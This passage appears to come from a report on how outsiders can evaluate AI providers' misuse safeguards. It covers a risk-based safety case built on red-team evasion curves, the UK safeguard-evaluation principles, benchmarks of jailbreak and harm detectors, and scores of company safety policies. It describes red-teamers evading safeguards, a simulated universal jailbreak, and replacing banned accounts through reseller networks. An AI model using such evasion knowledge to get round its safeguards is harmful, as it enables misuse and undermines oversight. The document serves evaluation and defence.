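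*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through the second kind for a hypothetical developer. It considers attackers with little relevant experience and less than $30,000.

First, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what such a person would need to ask. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer grades each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). This gives a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got answered after a given time spent evading the safeguards.

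The developer measures the effect of bans separately, because banning the red-teamers would interrupt the first test. When the system would have banned them, it notifies them and adds a time penalty. The penalty is based on how long a second team takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts adjust that time to account for illegal methods that the team cannot use.

The next step is to estimate how many attackers would tolerate the delay. In a simplified example with invented numbers, an attacker with an unguarded model needs 30 days. Evading the safeguards adds 40 days and replacing banned accounts adds 20, for a total of 90. Experts think that 20 people a year would try, and that half of them would persist for 30 days but only 5% for 90. They give anyone who persists long enough a 2% chance of carrying out an attack that kills 1,000 people.

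expected deaths per year without safeguards = 20 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 200

expected deaths per year with safeguards = 20 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 1,000 = 20

If experts expect five deaths a year without the model, the guarded model adds 15. A developer that had set its limit at 25 could release it.

Clymer and colleagues replace the single deadline with continuous curves:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

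Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success after time *t* is *p(t)*, and *f(t)* describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers, patient and impatient. Safeguards stretch *p(t)*, so a chance of success that used to take 30 days now takes 90. The developer then subtracts the risk that would exist without the model. (The paper's formula for that existing risk contains the curve for the unguarded model, apparently a misprint.)

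Finally, the developer has to plan for safeguards failing after release. Under the policies in the paper, red-teaming continues throughout deployment, and the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access within a month of a warning that risk will exceed the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak that made every safeguard useless. In their example, the risk took three months to exceed the limit because attackers still needed time to do the work, so responding within a month was fast enough.

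### Which inputs are guesses

Estimates of the number of attempts, the damage, attackers' patience and their chance of success without AI all come from expert opinion. Estimates of their chance of success with an unguarded model draw on capability tests, but experts still have to turn test scores into a probability. Trials that compare people working with and without the model would be better evidence. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of nine leading companies had run such a trial on the flagship models it assessed.

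The red-team curves are measurements, although the developer has to extrapolate them and assume that real novices are no better than the red team. The estimate for bans is less certain. If the second team ignored reseller networks, which can supply replacement accounts quickly, the example's estimate of 20 days would be far too high.

Small changes to the guesses can reverse the decision. If 15% of attackers, rather than 5%, would persist for 90 days, the guarded model's expected deaths rise from 20 to 60, and the developer should not release it. More red-teaming would not show which percentage is right.

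Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, though they think developers can make all of them cautious. They call the calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They assume in the simulation that a new jailbreak does not attract more attackers, although a widely publicised one might. The formula may also underestimate the benefit of detection, because it counts only delay and leaves out arrests that end an attempt.

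The one-month response is also arbitrary, as they say. It would be useless against an attack that takes hours, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. The method therefore suits biological weapons much better than cyber attacks. Even for biological weapons, it is mainly useful for showing which numbers determine the answer, so that others can dispute them.

### The British principles

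The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* set out a more general process, on which Clymer and colleagues built. It has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they work, with outsiders either collecting or checking some of it.
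4. Plan regular reassessment, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and explain why to outside reviewers.

The first step matters most when judging a provider, because it makes it harder to choose the standard after seeing the results. The principles do not set a pass mark, but the AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the safety case as a way to derive one from an acceptable level of risk.

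Evaluations still focus on whether the model gives a harmful answer. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* points out that these evaluations do not fully cover access controls or monitoring after release. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. For example, a good result for a consumer chatbot is poor evidence about a business service that does not store conversations.

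### Independent benchmarks

Benchmarks let a reviewer compare detectors on the same cases, but their results can quickly become outdated. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used their new benchmark, BELLS, to compare five specialised detectors on the market with general-purpose models that they simply asked whether a request was harmful. All six general-purpose models in the main ranking scored higher overall than the specialised detectors. Two of the specialised detectors caught none of the plainly worded requests about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

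Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the requests it had separately classified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. Adding a separate harm check could therefore help, even if the same model performs it.

A year later, the specialised products had largely caught up on plain requests. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers and also measured delay and cost. The best systems of both types caught 93% to 96% of ordinary harmful content, and the specialised ones were typically about five times faster.

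Disguised requests were harder to classify. The specialised detector with the highest recall on jailbreaks caught 95.3% of them, but it also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was mostly reacting to the style. General models had a median false positive rate of 14.2% on these harmless requests, compared with 50.4% for specialised detectors. Newer general models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks, so upgrading the model behind a detector may not improve recall much.

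Waibl and colleagues also found a flaw in their own test. One detector, a small Mistral model, scored about 97% on a test that included examples written by another Mistral model. After they had a different model paraphrase those examples, its score fell to 94%, while the other detectors' scores barely changed. They suspect the detector was responding to the other Mistral model's writing style. Providers that use their own model to write test cases could inflate their results in the same way.

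Neither benchmark includes multi-turn conversations, agents, real traffic or the in-house classifiers of companies like Anthropic. The benchmarks are most useful to businesses choosing which detector to buy, and they can't show whether a frontier provider would notice a misuse campaign.

*BioTIER*, a benchmark from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests the models themselves. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports results for 52 models on 542 expert-written prompts. The most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, and the least cautious refused under 10%. Nearly every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts.

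The scores also changed while SecureBio was finishing the work. Within three months, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30% after Google added a filter outside the model. GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less cautious over the same period. A reviewer should check the date of each result and ask for a new test after each change. Refusal scores also don't measure whether the provider would link a user's accounts or investigate them.

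### What outsiders can see

Companies publish too little for an outsider to judge their detection. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so known solutions exist for much of the shortfall.

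No company set a clear, measurable standard for its misuse safeguards, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Only OpenAI and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, described outside verification of those safeguards, and both left it to their own discretion. Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest on monitoring whether safeguards keep working, with 43%, and six companies scored 10% or less. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

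These scores measure written promises. A company may do more than it publishes, or break its promises, and a policy can score well even if its threshold is badly chosen. Stelling and colleagues work for SaferAI, which helped write the policy of G42, the company they ranked third. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

The newer Safety Index reached similar conclusions with a broader method. Seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 2026, including a survey that five of the companies answered. No company scored above a C+ overall. The Future of Life Institute reports that thresholds are still rarely quantitative and that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Developers pay some of the outside testers, and many companies disclose little about testers' freedom to publish. The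 overall grades also cover subjects such as whistleblowing and military use, so they are a poor guide to detection.

*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* is a narrower and more favourable review, covering four companies that say their best models might have dangerous biological capabilities. It credits OpenAI and especially Anthropic with outlining their classifier-based safeguards reasonably well and giving decent supporting evidence. That judgement concerns attempts to get dangerous answers. Companies publish far less about linking accounts or acting on alerts.

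### Questions for a reviewer

Some of the evidence a reviewer needs would help attackers if it became public. A government institute or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement could examine it and publish a summary. Reviewers without such access should record the answer as unknown instead of assuming it favors the provider. If they can get only one item on the list, it should be the results of planted campaigns, because those are the only cases where anyone knows how much misuse took place.

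| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| What must the detection stop, and how reliably? | A written standard that names the harm, the attackers and the pass mark, dated before the tests |
| Would it catch a whole campaign? | Results of every planted campaign, including failures, with the work completed and the accounts still open when the provider acted |
| Are the tests independent? | Cases that outsiders wrote and the provider kept out of training, and a contract that lets testers publish bad results |
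| How many innocent people does it affect? | An outside check of a random sample of real flags, with separate rates for groups such as biologists and security testers |
| Where is monitoring weaker or absent? | The share of traffic under each type of monitoring, for every model, platform and storage arrangement |
| How quickly does the provider act? | Dates of the first known misuse, first alarm, first human review and ban for all serious cases in a period |
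| Do bans last? | The number of operators who returned, how the provider recognised them, and results from authorised testers who tried to return |
| Does the detection still work? | The same tests repeated after each change to the model or detectors, and a deadline for fixing failures |
| How much does the risk estimate depend on guesses? | The full calculation, repeated with the highest and lowest expert answers |
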